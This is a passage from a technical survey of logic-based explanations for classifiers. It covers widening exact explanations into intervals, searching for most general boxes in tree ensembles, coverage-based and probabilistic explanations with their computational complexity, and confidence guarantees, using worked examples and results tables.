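The exact minimal explanation of the high-risk prediction fixes the patient's age at 65 and weight at 85. It doesn't apply to someone aged 66, even though the model makes the same prediction for that person. An interval explanation is also proved, but it allows each feature a range or set of values. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* starts from an exact minimal explanation S and gives each feature i in S a set Eᵢ of allowed values, which includes the input's own value. The sets must meet this condition:

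for every x in the input space, if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

It must also be impossible to enlarge any of the sets without breaking the condition. Features outside S can still take any value.

For the high-risk patient, the result is the best box from the earlier comparison with centred cubes. It spans ages 60 to 80 and weights 80 to 150, and covers 23% of the input space.

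### Moving one bound at a time

The widening algorithm processes the features one at a time. For a numerical feature, it first uses a solver to check whether the upper bound can be raised to the top of the feature's domain. If the solver finds a counterexample, the algorithm instead raises the bound in small steps and stops at the last value that passes the check. It then lowers the lower bound in the same way.

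With the patient's weight still fixed at 85, the algorithm can raise the upper age limit straight to 80. It can't lower the other limit to 20, because the model predicts low risk for a 20-year-old of that weight. Moving down a year at a time, it reaches 60 and finds a counterexample at 59. It then widens the weight range in the same way, but each check now has to hold for every age from 60 to 80.

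The size of the steps affects both how much computation is needed and how many cases the explanation covers. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* illustrates this with a model that grades students. The final score is the larger of the project mark and a coursework mark, which equals 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student gets a B with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project. An exact minimal explanation is "quiz is 5 and project is 8".

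The algorithm can lower the quiz mark to 0, because the project alone secures a B, but it can't raise the mark to 10, because a student with full marks in the exam and homework would then get an A. It raises the mark in steps of 0.2 and stops at 6.6. It then widens the project mark to the range 7 to 8.8.

The true limits are just under 6.67 for the quiz and just under 9 for the project. If all marks are equally likely, the box found with steps of 0.2 covers 11.9% of students, compared with a possible 13.3%, and finding it takes 24 solver calls. Steps of 0.02 would raise coverage to 13.2% but take 189 calls. With steps of 2, the algorithm couldn't widen the range for the project mark. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the limit, is as precise as small steps but needs far fewer calls.

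For a feature with unordered values, the algorithm tries adding each value in turn. Another example model predicts an accident risk for drivers who are not in the adult age group and whose car is red, blue, green or black. The exact minimal explanation for a young driver with a red car fixes both values and covers 1 in 18 combinations of age group and colour. The widened explanation allows young or senior drivers and all four colours, so it covers 8 in 18.

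For tree ensembles, the algorithm needs no step size because it can move each bound from one threshold to the next. For instance, it widens the earlier iris explanation from "petal length is 1.4" to "petal length is below 2.45".

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* tested the method on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets. Computing an interval explanation took 7.1 seconds on average. The average was under 10 seconds on 33 of the datasets, but on one cancer dataset with 33 features it was 144 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for the exact minimal explanation alone. Explanations became wider on all but three datasets. Those three presumably have only yes/no features, which can't be widened because allowing both values is the same as dropping the feature, and a minimal explanation has no features that can be dropped.

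### Why the starting explanation matters

Widening produces a box that can't grow in any direction, but starting from a different minimal explanation may produce a larger box. For the low-risk patient aged 40 who weighs 60, {age} and {weight} are both exact minimal explanations, and the algorithm returns one or the other depending on the order in which it deletes features. Widening {weight} gives "weight below 80", which covers 30% of the input space, while widening {age} gives "age below 60", which covers 67%.

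Both of these explanations use one feature, so counting features doesn't help to choose between them. Choosing the explanation with the fewest features can even mean choosing the one that covers fewer cases. Suppose a model approves an application if two yes/no conditions both hold, or if the applicant lives in one particular region out of ten. For an applicant who qualifies both ways, the smallest explanation is the region. If all combinations of feature values are equally likely, the region covers a tenth of them, while the longer explanation with the two yes/no conditions covers a quarter.

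For the high-risk patient, every order of deletion and widening leads to the same answer, because the high-risk region is itself a box.

### Searching for the most general explanation

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, search for the exact box with the largest coverage. Their coverage measure, described in the first section, is a product of one fraction per feature. Solvers are better at maximising sums than products, so the search maximises the sum of the logarithms of these fractions, which gives the same winner. It uses one solver to propose boxes and another to check them:

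1. Propose the largest box that contains the input and breaks none of the constraints collected so far.
2. Search the box for an input that gets a different prediction.
3. If there is one, change as many of its features as possible back to the explained input's values while the prediction stays different. Then add a constraint that every later box must exclude this counterexample, and return to step 1.
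4. If there is none, stop and return the box.

For the high-risk patient, the first proposed box is the whole input space. Suppose the checker finds a low-risk person aged 40 who weighs 60. Changing the weight to the patient's 85 leaves the prediction at low risk, so only a limit on age can exclude this counterexample. The model treats all ages below 60 alike, so the age range of every later box must start at 60 or above.

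The second proposal is "age from 60 to 80, any weight", which covers 33%. The checker finds a low-risk 65-year-old who weighs 60, so later boxes must also exclude weights below 80. The third proposal is the 23% box, which has no counterexample.

For the low-risk patient, the search avoids the poor choice that the deletion algorithm can make. The first counterexample might be a patient aged 70 who weighs 100. Changing either value back to the low-risk patient's would make the prediction low risk again, so a box must exclude either ages of 60 and over or weights of 80 and over. The largest box that satisfies this constraint is "age below 60", and it passes the check.

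The first box to pass is always the largest exact one, because the search tries larger boxes first and each constraint rules out only boxes that contain a known counterexample. However, in the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of intervals per feature.

The number of rounds was manageable on the small datasets that Izza and colleagues tested. They explained 25 predictions for each of 12 numerical datasets, using random forests and boosted trees. The table gives average coverage in percent, first for ordinary widening and then for the most general explanation. The times are for finding the latter with the integer programming solver that finished every case.

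| Dataset | Forest, coverage | Forest, time | Boosted trees, coverage | Boosted trees, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 2.6 → 8.9 | 2.2 s | 1.3 → 17.8 | 1.6 s |
| appendicitis | 5.3 → 18.4 | 97 s | 6.6 → 24.3 | 0.9 s |
| banknote | 11.8 → 24.1 | 21 s | 18.2 → 21.3 | 16 s |
| breast-cancer | 15.4 → 23.3 | 0.3 s | 0.4 → 2.2 | 11 s |
| bupa | 0.39 → 4.2 | 13 s | 0.49 → 2.8 | 19 s |
| car | 52.4 → 53.6 | 0.1 s | 26.5 → 26.9 | 0.2 s |
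| ecoli | 3.2 → 7.2 | 54 s | 2.9 → 5.3 | 84 s |
| haberman | 6.5 → 8.7 | 0.9 s | 1.4 → 2.7 | 3.3 s |
| iris | 9.7 → 9.9 | 0.6 s | 20.6 → 22.3 | 0.4 s |
| lupus | 19.9 → 26.6 | 0.9 s | 16.6 → 19.5 | 0.3 s |
| new-thyroid | 10.0 → 12.6 | 8.6 s | 4.6 → 7.4 | 2.7 s |
| wine-recog | 1.5 → 3.5 | 196 s | 6.2 → 14.0 | 3.8 s |

For forests, average coverage at least doubled on five datasets and rose more than tenfold on bupa, a dataset about liver disorders. On car and iris, ordinary widening was already close to the best possible. In one extreme case, a prediction of the boosted trees on bupa, the most general explanation covered 98,000 times as much of the input space as the widened one.

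On the lupus data, the forest's most general explanations used 1.8 features on average, compared with 1.4 for the widened explanations, but still covered more cases.

The search took an average of about 33 seconds per forest prediction, compared with about a quarter of a second for ordinary widening. The number of rounds ranged from about 2 on car to 141 on wine-recog. No dataset had more than 21 features, so these results don't show how the search would perform with hundreds of features.

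Even the largest exact box can be small. The most general explanations for the forest on bupa cover 4.2% of the input space on average, and a better solver couldn't improve on that, because every larger box around those inputs contains exceptions. Covering more would require a different shape of explanation or a weaker guarantee. These percentages also count every combination of values equally, so some of the added coverage may be cases that never occur.

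### Onestep and Twostep

Models that aren't made of trees don't have a short list of thresholds to try. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) replaces the small steps with optimisation. To raise an upper bound, its Onestep method uses the solver to find the lowest value of the feature, above the input's own, at which the prediction can change, and sets the new bound just below it. In the grading example, a single solver call would put the upper bound for the quiz just under 6.67.

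They applied Onestep to linear support vector machines, which classify an input by whether a weighted sum of its features is above or below a threshold, and to neural networks with one hidden layer. For the linear models, computing each bound is a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. For the networks, the solver also has to search over which neurons are active, which is much harder in the worst case.

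Onestep widens each feature as far as it can before moving to the next, so widening the first feature can leave no room to widen the others. Twostep is meant to widen the features more evenly. Its first pass moves each bound only part of the way, for example half. Its second pass then widens every feature as far as the others allow.

Suppose the model in the running example instead predicts high risk whenever age and weight add up to at least 140. The patient's total is 150, so age and weight can fall by up to 10 points combined without changing the prediction.

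| Feature widened first | Onestep | Coverage | Twostep (half) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | age 65–80, weight 75–150 | 19% | age 62.5–80, weight 77.5–150 | 21% |
| Age | age 55–80, weight 85–150 | 27% | age 57.5–80, weight 82.5–150 | 25% |

With weight first, Onestep uses all 10 points on weight, and Twostep finds a better box. With age first, Onestep happens to find the best possible box, and Twostep finds a worse one. Dividing the points between features is therefore a sensible rule of thumb when the best order is unknown, but it doesn't guarantee more coverage.

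Rocha Filho and colleagues give an example from the iris data in which sharing helps. Onestep allows petal lengths from 1.00 to 1.40 and petal widths from 0.10 to 0.30. The flower being explained has a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.3, so Onestep could not raise either upper bound above the flower's own value. Twostep narrows the range for sepal width from 2.51–4.40 to 2.84–4.40, which lets the upper bounds for petal length and width rise to 1.73 and 0.38. The explanation then covers 13 flowers in the dataset instead of 8.

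They compared the two methods on 12 datasets with 4 to 34 features, counting how many records each explanation covered. The largest average gain in coverage was 72.6%, from 1.46 to 2.52 records, for a neural network that classifies types of glass. Twostep took 55.65% longer there, 0.52 seconds instead of 0.34. Every explanation covers its own record, so the number of other records covered rose from about 0.5 to 1.5.

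The gains on banknote data were smaller in percentage terms but more useful. Coverage rose from 36 to 51 records for the support vector machine and from 25 to 34 for the network. Average coverage fell slightly for the support vector machine on a dataset about students' knowledge, where Twostep covered fewer records than Onestep for 89 predictions and more for 60.

With either method, the average explanation covered little more than its own record on most of the datasets with 13 or more features. On radar data with 34 features, Twostep took up to two and a half times as long to explain the network's predictions but covered no more records. When Rocha Filho and colleagues measured coverage on artificial inputs close to the explained ones, Twostep did better more often than worse on every dataset, including those with many features. The boxes therefore grew, but not enough to include another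 real record.

Both methods start from one exact minimal explanation, so, like ordinary widening, they can miss a larger box based on other features. Rocha Filho and colleagues compared Twostep only with Onestep, so their experiments don't show how close either method comes to the largest exact box.

### When some combinations are impossible

Coverage can also help choose between explanations when features depend on each other. As the previous section explained, a solver can ignore impossible inputs when it searches for counterexamples, but Cooper and Amgoud show that this can create many unhelpful explanations.

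In one example, a model has two features, sex and pregnancy, and predicts class 1 for anyone who is female or pregnant. Only women can be pregnant, so a pregnant man is an impossible input. For a pregnant woman, "is female" and "is pregnant" are both exact minimal explanations. The second is redundant because the first covers all pregnant women as well as women who aren't pregnant.

An explanation can even mention a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the model predicts class 1 for everyone who is not pregnant and ignores sex. If we consider only possible inputs, "is male" is an exact minimal explanation for a man's prediction, because no man is pregnant. The explanation is true, but it could wrongly suggest that the model uses sex.

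The number of such explanations can grow exponentially. For example, suppose a test has 20 questions, and the data record each answer and whether the student passed, which requires at least 10 correct answers. The model uses only whether the student passed. If a student answers all 20 questions correctly, any 10 of those answers guarantee the prediction. As with the 20 approval criteria in an earlier section, there are a very large number of minimal explanations, and only one of them, that the student passed, matches what the model uses.

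Cooper and Amgoud's solution is a coverage-based explanation, a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction for every possible input that has them. No other such set may cover all the same possible inputs and at least one more. For the pregnant woman, only "is female" remains. In the second example, "is not pregnant" remains and "is male" drops out. In the test example, "passed" covers every passing student, so it replaces all the lists of answers.

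Without constraints, this definition makes no difference to minimal explanations, because dropping a feature from a set always makes it cover more inputs, and two different sets of feature values never cover the same ones. Constraints can give different sets the same coverage. If two conditions always occur together, for example, an explanation with either one covers the same inputs as an explanation with both. Cooper and Amgoud therefore define a stricter version that removes unnecessary features and keeps only one explanation from each group with identical coverage.

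An explanation can be coverage-based even if another covers more inputs, as long as no other explanation covers all the same inputs and more. For the low-risk patient, "age is 40" and "weight is 60" both qualify, since each covers people the other doesn't. The search for the most general explanation instead compares how much each one covers, so it can choose between explanations that only partly overlap.

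Checking whether an explanation is coverage-based is harder than checking whether it is sufficient, because it also requires showing that no broader explanation is sufficient. Ruling out each broader candidate requires finding an input that it covers but for which the model makes a different prediction. The problem is therefore at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, like finding a smallest explanation for a neural network. One can find a coverage-based explanation by starting with any sufficient explanation and repeatedly replacing it with a broader one. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the number of replacements is at most the number of features, but each replacement requires solving the harder problem. The sample-based versions described earlier avoid this computation.

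### Coverage reasons in PyXAI

The same idea can produce intervals if one treats every threshold test in a tree ensemble as a separate yes/no condition. These conditions depend on each other, because an income above $30,000 is also above $20,000. PyXAI's documentation page *Coverage Reasons* gives the example of a random forest that approves loans. An applicant earns $33,000 and has a permanent job. An income above $20,000, an income above $30,000 and a permanent job each guarantee approval. PyXAI calls a coverage-based explanation a "coverage reason". An income above $30,000 does not qualify as one, because it covers fewer people than an income above $20,000. The other two conditions qualify, and the order in which the software processes the features determines which one the user sees.

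On a real credit dataset with 14 features, a forest of 100 trees contained 1,473 such conditions, and the coverage reason for one applicant had 473 of them. Most were redundant because one threshold can imply many others. PyXAI condensed them into nine readable conditions, such as a range from 4.5 to 18.5 for one feature. Nine conditions on 14 features may still describe a narrow group, and the example doesn't include the share of applicants they cover. Coverage reasons aren't always minimal, so PyXAI has a separate function that removes unnecessary conditions.

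### Guaranteeing the model's confidence

All these explanations guarantee the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. The confidence might be 98% for the explained input and 51% for another input that the same explanation covers. Widening makes such a gap more likely because it moves each bound until the prediction is about to change.

Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, extend the guarantee to confidence for boosted trees with two classes. Such a model predicts the class +1 if its total score is at least 0, and converts the score to a probability:

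p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score(x)))

An explanation's minimum confidence threshold is the score closest to 0 among all the inputs it covers. In a small example with two trees, fixing an iris's petal width at 1.9 guarantees that the model predicts setosa, but the score can be −5 or −3 depending on the petal length. These scores correspond to 99.3% and 95.3% confidence in setosa, so the threshold is −3 and the explanation guarantees at least 95.3% confidence.

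The deletion algorithm can compute an explanation with a chosen level of confidence if its test is changed. The solver finds the worst score among the covered inputs, rather than checking whether any of them gets the other class. The algorithm drops a feature only if this score still meets the chosen threshold. A threshold of 0 gives an ordinary exact minimal explanation. The threshold can't be stricter than the explained input's own score, because the explanation always covers that input.

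In census data, the model was 98% confident in its prediction for one person. An ordinary explanation with five features guaranteed a confidence of only 51%. When Chagas and colleagues required at least half of the original score, the algorithm returned six features that guaranteed 89%. The new explanation replaced age and occupation with three other features rather than adding one feature to the original five.

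They explained 100 predictions per class on four datasets. The table gives averages for class +1. Each entry after the first column of figures shows the guaranteed confidence and the number of features.

| Dataset | Confidence for the explained input | Ordinary explanation | At least half the score | At least three quarters of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (telescope data) | 0.84 | 0.59 / 3.5 | 0.77 / 4.4 | 0.81 / 5.3 |
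| Adult (census data) | 0.87 | 0.58 / 4.9 | 0.79 / 5.6 | 0.84 / 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 0.99 | 0.62 / 3.3 | 0.97 / 6.0 | 0.99 / 8.0 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.92 | 0.52 / 13.3 | 0.83 / 17.5 | 0.89 / 19.1 |

Ordinary explanations guaranteed little more than the class, especially for emails. A stronger guarantee usually required more features, but depending on the dataset and class, 1% to 34% of predictions had another explanation of the same length that guaranteed higher confidence.

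Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest because six more features are about a tenth of the 57 in the email data. They didn't measure the effect on coverage, which could be much larger. Fixing six more yes/no features would divide coverage by 64 if all combinations were equally likely, and fixing exact values of numerical features would usually reduce it more.

Their explanations fix exact values, but the same worst-case test could also limit how far an interval widens. Suppose that, under the formula above, the model that adds age and weight is 50% confident at a total of 140 and 73% confident at the patient's total of 150. The largest exact box covers 27% of the input space but guarantees only 50% confidence. Requiring at least 60% confidence raises the minimum total to about 144 and reduces the largest box to 23% of the input space. Requiring 70% reduces it to 18%.

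## Allowing exceptions: explanations that hold with a stated probability

The explanations in the previous section cover more cases but still allow no exceptions. One can also shorten an explanation by letting it fail for a stated share of inputs. A set S of the input's features is a probabilistic sufficient set if

Pr[ f(x) = f(v) given that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S ] ≥ δ

where x comes from a stated distribution and the user chooses δ. If every input is possible and δ is 1, this is an ordinary sufficient set. The left-hand side is the precision of the rule that fixes the features in S, which Anchors estimates from altered copies.

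If all inputs are equally likely, the probability of a high-risk prediction is 0.70 when only the high-risk patient's age is fixed at 65, and 0.33 when only the weight is fixed at 85. With δ = 0.7, the explanation shrinks from {age, weight} to {age}. If ages and weights are whole numbers, it then covers 1 in 61 inputs instead of 1 in 6,161, but it is wrong for three in ten of them. It can also contradict other explanations, whereas exact explanations never contradict each other. For example, the model predicts low risk for a 65-year-old who weighs 60, and {weight} explains this exactly, but the same person also satisfies "age is 65", the explanation for a high-risk prediction.

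Sometimes a small loss of certainty lets an explanation cover far more inputs. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes/no features. The model adds 1,000 points if the first feature is present and 1 point for each of the others present, and it predicts "yes" from 1,250 points. For an input with every feature present, an exact explanation needs the first feature and any 250 others, so it covers only 1 in 2²⁵¹ of the possible inputs. An explanation that fixes only the first feature covers half of them. Within that half, a random input gets about 500 points from the other features, twice what it needs, and the prediction holds with a probability of at least 0.999999.

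### When dropping one feature at a time fails

Fixing an extra feature can lower the probability. Suppose a model predicts 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and the input to explain is (0, 1).

| Features fixed | Probability of the prediction 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The running example has the same form, since the model predicts low risk for anyone who is under 60 or weighs less than 80. For the 65-year-old who weighs 60, the probability of a low-risk prediction is 0.77 with no features fixed and 0.30 with only age fixed.

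This breaks the deletion algorithm, which relies on a failed test staying failed as more features become free. If δ = 0.75 and the algorithm tries dropping x₂ first, it keeps x₂, because fixing only x₁ gives a probability of 0.5. It then drops x₁ and stops at {x₂}, which is not minimal because the empty set already reaches 0.75.

A second pass would drop x₂ as well, but repeated passes can also stop while a smaller explanation exists. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a tree with three yes/no features that predicts 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the probability that the tree predicts 1 is 1 with all three features fixed, 0.5 with any two fixed, and 5/8 with none fixed. With δ = 5/8, the algorithm can't drop any single feature from the full set, although dropping all three together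 would meet the threshold.

Arenas and colleagues prove that repeated passes find a minimal set if the model is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the prediction from 1 to 0. The model "x₁ or x₂" is monotone, unlike the three-feature tree.

An empty explanation may be minimal, but it shows only that the prediction is common. In the running example, the empty explanation is the smallest one for every low-risk prediction when δ is at most 0.77. To be useful, δ has to be higher than the share of all inputs that get the predicted class.

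### How hard the search is

Finding a small probabilistic sufficient set involves searching through candidate sets and working out how often the prediction holds for each one. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, analysed both parts for models written as logical circuits, which are a special case of neural networks. For δ from 0.5 up to but not including 1, deciding whether some set of at most k features preserves the prediction with probability at least δ is NP^PP-complete. The NP part corresponds to the search and the PP part to the counting. Computer scientists generally assume that this class is much harder than NP. The counting is needed because the algorithm has to establish how many counterexamples there are, whereas an exact check only has to establish whether there are any.

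Sampling makes the counting manageable because, by a standard bound, about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many features the model has. The estimate is enough to tell whether a set of features reaches δ unless the true probability is very close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also studied an easier version of the problem that only requires distinguishing sets that reach δ from sets that miss it by a clear margin.

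The search remains hard even then. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−a) of the smallest one, where d is the number of features and a is any positive number. With 10,000 features and a = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000, which is hardly better than returning all the features.

The counting is easy for decision trees, because one can add up the inputs that reach each leaf. But Arenas and colleagues prove that finding a smallest set for a tree is still hard for every fixed δ. Allowing exceptions also makes it hard to find a minimal set when δ is part of the problem, whereas an exact minimal explanation of a tree can be found in polynomial time.

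Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that approximation doesn't make the problem tractable for trees either, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. For example, suppose that in a tree with 10,000 features, either ten features are enough for a probability of 0.75, or no set of fewer than 9,990 reaches even 0.25. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell such cases apart as trees grow.

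These are worst cases. Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for trees in which each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, which lets the algorithm process the subtrees almost independently. For other trees, they encode the problem, including its arithmetic, as logical constraints and report that SAT solvers can solve practical cases.

### How much shorter explanations get in practice

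In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) settle for locally minimal sets, from which no single feature can be dropped, although several together might be. They use the deletion algorithm but replace the solver call with a count.

In one of their examples, a tree has three features with 4, 4 and 2 possible values, and the exact minimal explanation fixes the first and third. If only the third is fixed, 16 inputs remain. Of these, 15 reach leaves with the predicted class (3, 3 and 9 inputs) and 1 reaches a leaf with the other class. The probability of the predicted class is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, so the third feature alone is enough when δ = 0.93.

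They tested the method on trees for seven datasets, explaining up to 500 predictions for each. The table gives the average number of features, with the average precision in brackets.

| Dataset | No exceptions | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (census) | 6.9 | 6.3 (98.6%) | 5.8 (95.2%) |
| dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1 (99.7%) | 4.0 (98.8%) |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 4.9 | 4.0 (98.1%) | 3.3 (95.4%) |
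| letter | 8.2 | 8.0 (99.5%) | 7.8 (97.8%) |
| soybean | 6.5 | 6.4 (99.8%) | 6.1 (98.2%) |
| spambase (emails) | 7.5 | 3.8 (96.5%) | 2.4 (92.2%) |
| texture | 6.2 | 5.4 (99.4%) | 5.4 (99.4%) |

Only the email explanations became much shorter. Across all seven datasets, allowing 5% exceptions shortened the average explanation by 15%, and allowing 10% shortened it by 22%. Most of these trees apparently have few features that matter only rarely. Izza and colleagues don't report coverage, but under their assumption that all inputs are equally likely, dropping a feature from an explanation at least doubles its coverage.

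Their published algorithm makes only one pass over the features, so in cases like "x₁ or x₂" it can return a set that isn't even locally minimal. This rarely mattered in the tests, where at least 96% of the sets on every dataset were fully minimal. Using an SMT solver to search for the smallest sets removed at most another 0.2 features on average. The solver took up to 18 seconds per explanation, while the deletion algorithm took about a hundredth of a second.

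The gains were larger for some naive Bayes classifiers. Counting is harder for these models, but the researchers could do it with a table of partial sums after rounding the weights to three decimals. They shortened only explanations with more features than a target number. On a mushroom dataset, with a target of seven features and δ = 0.95, the average length fell from 10.7 to 5.1, and the average precision was 96.5%.

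### Linear models

For linear models with yes/no features, Subercaseaux and colleagues can find a set very close to the smallest one in polynomial time. They assume every combination of feature values is equally likely. Each feature's score is how much its value in the input helps the prediction compared with the opposite value. For any number of fixed features, choosing those with the highest scores gives the highest probability that the prediction stays the same.

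In one example, the model computes 5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄ − x₅ and predicts 1 if the total is at least 5. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a total of 6. The features' scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1, so the algorithm fixes x₁, then x₃, then x₄. The probability that the prediction stays 1 rises from 0.25 with nothing fixed to 0.5, 0.875 and 1. Fixing other pairs of features gives much lower probabilities than fixing x₁ and x₃. For example, fixing x₂ and x₅ gives only 0.125.

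The remaining difficulty is deciding when to stop, because computing the probability exactly is hard even for a linear model. Estimating it by sampling works unless the probability after some step is almost exactly δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues choose the threshold at random from a narrow range around δ, so the probability is unlikely to be that close to the threshold. A bank that must not overstate the probability can set the range just above δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a customer would hardly care whether an explanation holds for 95% or 94.9997% of cases, but would care about its length.

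### Building one path of an imaginary tree

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm for explaining the predictions of any model that can be run and has yes/no features. The algorithm is based on a large decision tree that approximates the model, but it builds only the path that the explained input follows. The features on that path are the explanation.

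To choose each feature, the algorithm measures how sensitive the model is to noise, meaning how often its prediction changes when each feature has a small chance of being redrawn at random. It picks the feature that, when fixed, reduces this sensitivity most on average over the feature's two values. It then fixes that feature at the input's value and repeats. After fixing a set number of features, it stops and checks the precision by sampling. If the precision is too low, it reports that it found no explanation.

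Sensitivity to noise can reveal relevant features that precision misses. Suppose a model predicts 1 if exactly one of two particular features is 1, and ignores all the others. Fixing any single feature gives a precision of 0.5, whether the model uses it or not. A search that adds whichever feature raises precision most, as Anchors does without its beam, has no basis for choosing between them and may add every irrelevant feature first. If each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn, the prediction changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant one has no effect.

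Blanc and colleagues prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and that its explanations have a maximum length that doesn't depend on the number of features. This doesn't conflict with the hardness results, because the algorithm may fail for a chosen share of inputs. The maximum also depends on the average length of the smallest exact explanations over all inputs, so an explanation can be much longer than the shortest one for its own input.

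The proof assumes that all combinations of feature values are equally likely. Its upper bound on the length of an explanation grows with the thirtieth power of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed share of exceptions. For ε = 0.05, that factor is about 10³⁹, far more than the number of features in any dataset. The algorithm may find much shorter explanations than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a short one at practical settings.

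### Averaging over all inputs

It is easier to search for features that determine the model's predictions on average than for features that determine a particular prediction. Bassan and colleagues define the average for a set S as the probability that the prediction for a random input stays the same when the features in S keep their values and the rest are redrawn. The table compares this average with the probabilities for two patients in the running example.

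| Features fixed | Aged 65, weighs 85 (high risk) | Aged 65, weighs 60 (low risk) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Age | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Weight | 0.33 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers the average. Inputs that share the same values for the features in S form a group, and the average is the chance that two random members of a group get the same prediction. Fixing another feature splits the groups into smaller ones. Some of these can have more mixed predictions than the group they came from, as the group of 65-year-olds does, but predictions in the others are uniform enough to keep the average from falling.

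The deletion algorithm therefore works again. For decision trees with independent features, it finds a minimal set for the average in polynomial time, whereas the same task for a single prediction is NP-hard. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, the algorithm works for any model that runs in polynomial time, because it can compute the average by going through pairs of records. For neural networks and tree ensembles, explaining a single prediction remains NP-hard even with such a dataset.

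Small sets are also easier to approximate. In the running example, fixing the age adds 0.22 to the average if nothing else is fixed and 0.31 if the weight is already fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that when features are independent, a feature's contribution never shrinks as more features are fixed. For contrastive sets, where the aim is to change predictions by redrawing the features in the set, contributions never grow as the set gets larger.

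These patterns limit how much larger than necessary a set can be when a simple algorithm builds it by repeatedly adding the most useful feature. For contrastive sets, the size is at most the smallest possible size times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For sufficient sets, the limit has an extra term that depends on how much the contributions vary. For a single prediction, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any such limit unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one record.

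A set of features that does well on average can still explain a particular prediction poorly. With δ = 0.85, {age} is good enough on average, mostly because everyone under 60 is low risk. But it supports the high-risk patient's prediction with probability only 0.70, and it indicates the wrong class for the 65-year-old who weighs 60.

### Which inputs the probability counts

Most of these results assume that all combinations of feature values are equally likely, which makes counting simple but gives impossible and rare inputs as much weight as common ones. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe an explanation with δ = 0.95 as one that holds for 95% of loan applicants with the same profile. Under their assumption, it holds for 95% of the combinations of feature values that fit the profile, and the share of real applicants it holds for could be very different.

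Changing the distribution can also change which features the explanation needs. With δ = 0.9, the high-risk patient's explanation needs both age and weight over the whole input space, but only weight in the clinic for over-60s. With δ = 0.7, the explanation can be empty in the clinic, since 70% of the people there are high risk.

Izza and colleagues saw a similar effect when they measured the precision of Anchors rules over the whole input space. They ran Anchors once with the training data and once with uniformly drawn inputs. The uniform inputs gave much higher precision on four of the seven datasets, for example 94% instead of 77% on the census data and 97% instead of 69% on the chess data. A mismatch between distributions therefore probably explains part of the low precision that other researchers found by counting, but it can't explain all of it, because precision on the texture data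 was about 32% both times.

Using real records instead avoids impossible inputs, but too few records may match the fixed features. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 patients whose ages and weights are spread evenly over the whole numbers in their ranges. About 164 of them are 65 years old, enough to estimate the probability for {age} to within about 7 percentage points. Only one or two are 65 and weigh 85, and one of these may be the explained patient. As more features are fixed, the explained patient eventually becomes the only match, and the estimated probability is then 1 regardless of what the model predicts for other inputs.

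A compromise is to take each feature's distribution from the data but treat the features as independent. This gives common values more weight and leaves plenty of inputs to sample, but it still produces impossible combinations such as pregnant men. Arenas and colleagues leave open whether their fast algorithms for special kinds of tree can be extended to features that depend on each other.

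## Exact explanations of neural networks

Neural networks are harder for a solver to analyze than tree ensembles. In many networks, each internal neuron is a ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When a solver can tell which case applies to every neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. Each undecided neuron doubles the number of combinations, so 30 undecided neurons give about a billion, although a solver can often rule out many combinations at once.

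Images are harder still because every pixel is a feature. The deletion algorithm needs 784 checks for a 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit. Each pixel it drops can take any value in all later checks, which leaves more neurons undecided. Tests of Onestep and Twostep, whose explanations hold over the whole input space, used networks with one hidden layer and at most 34 features.

### Guarantees within a distance of the input

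Software for a closely related problem already exists. Verification tools check whether a small change to an input can alter a network's prediction. An input changed in this way is an adversarial example. A distance-restricted explanation uses the same kind of check. It is a set S of features that guarantees the prediction only for inputs within a distance ε of the explained one:

for every x with |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

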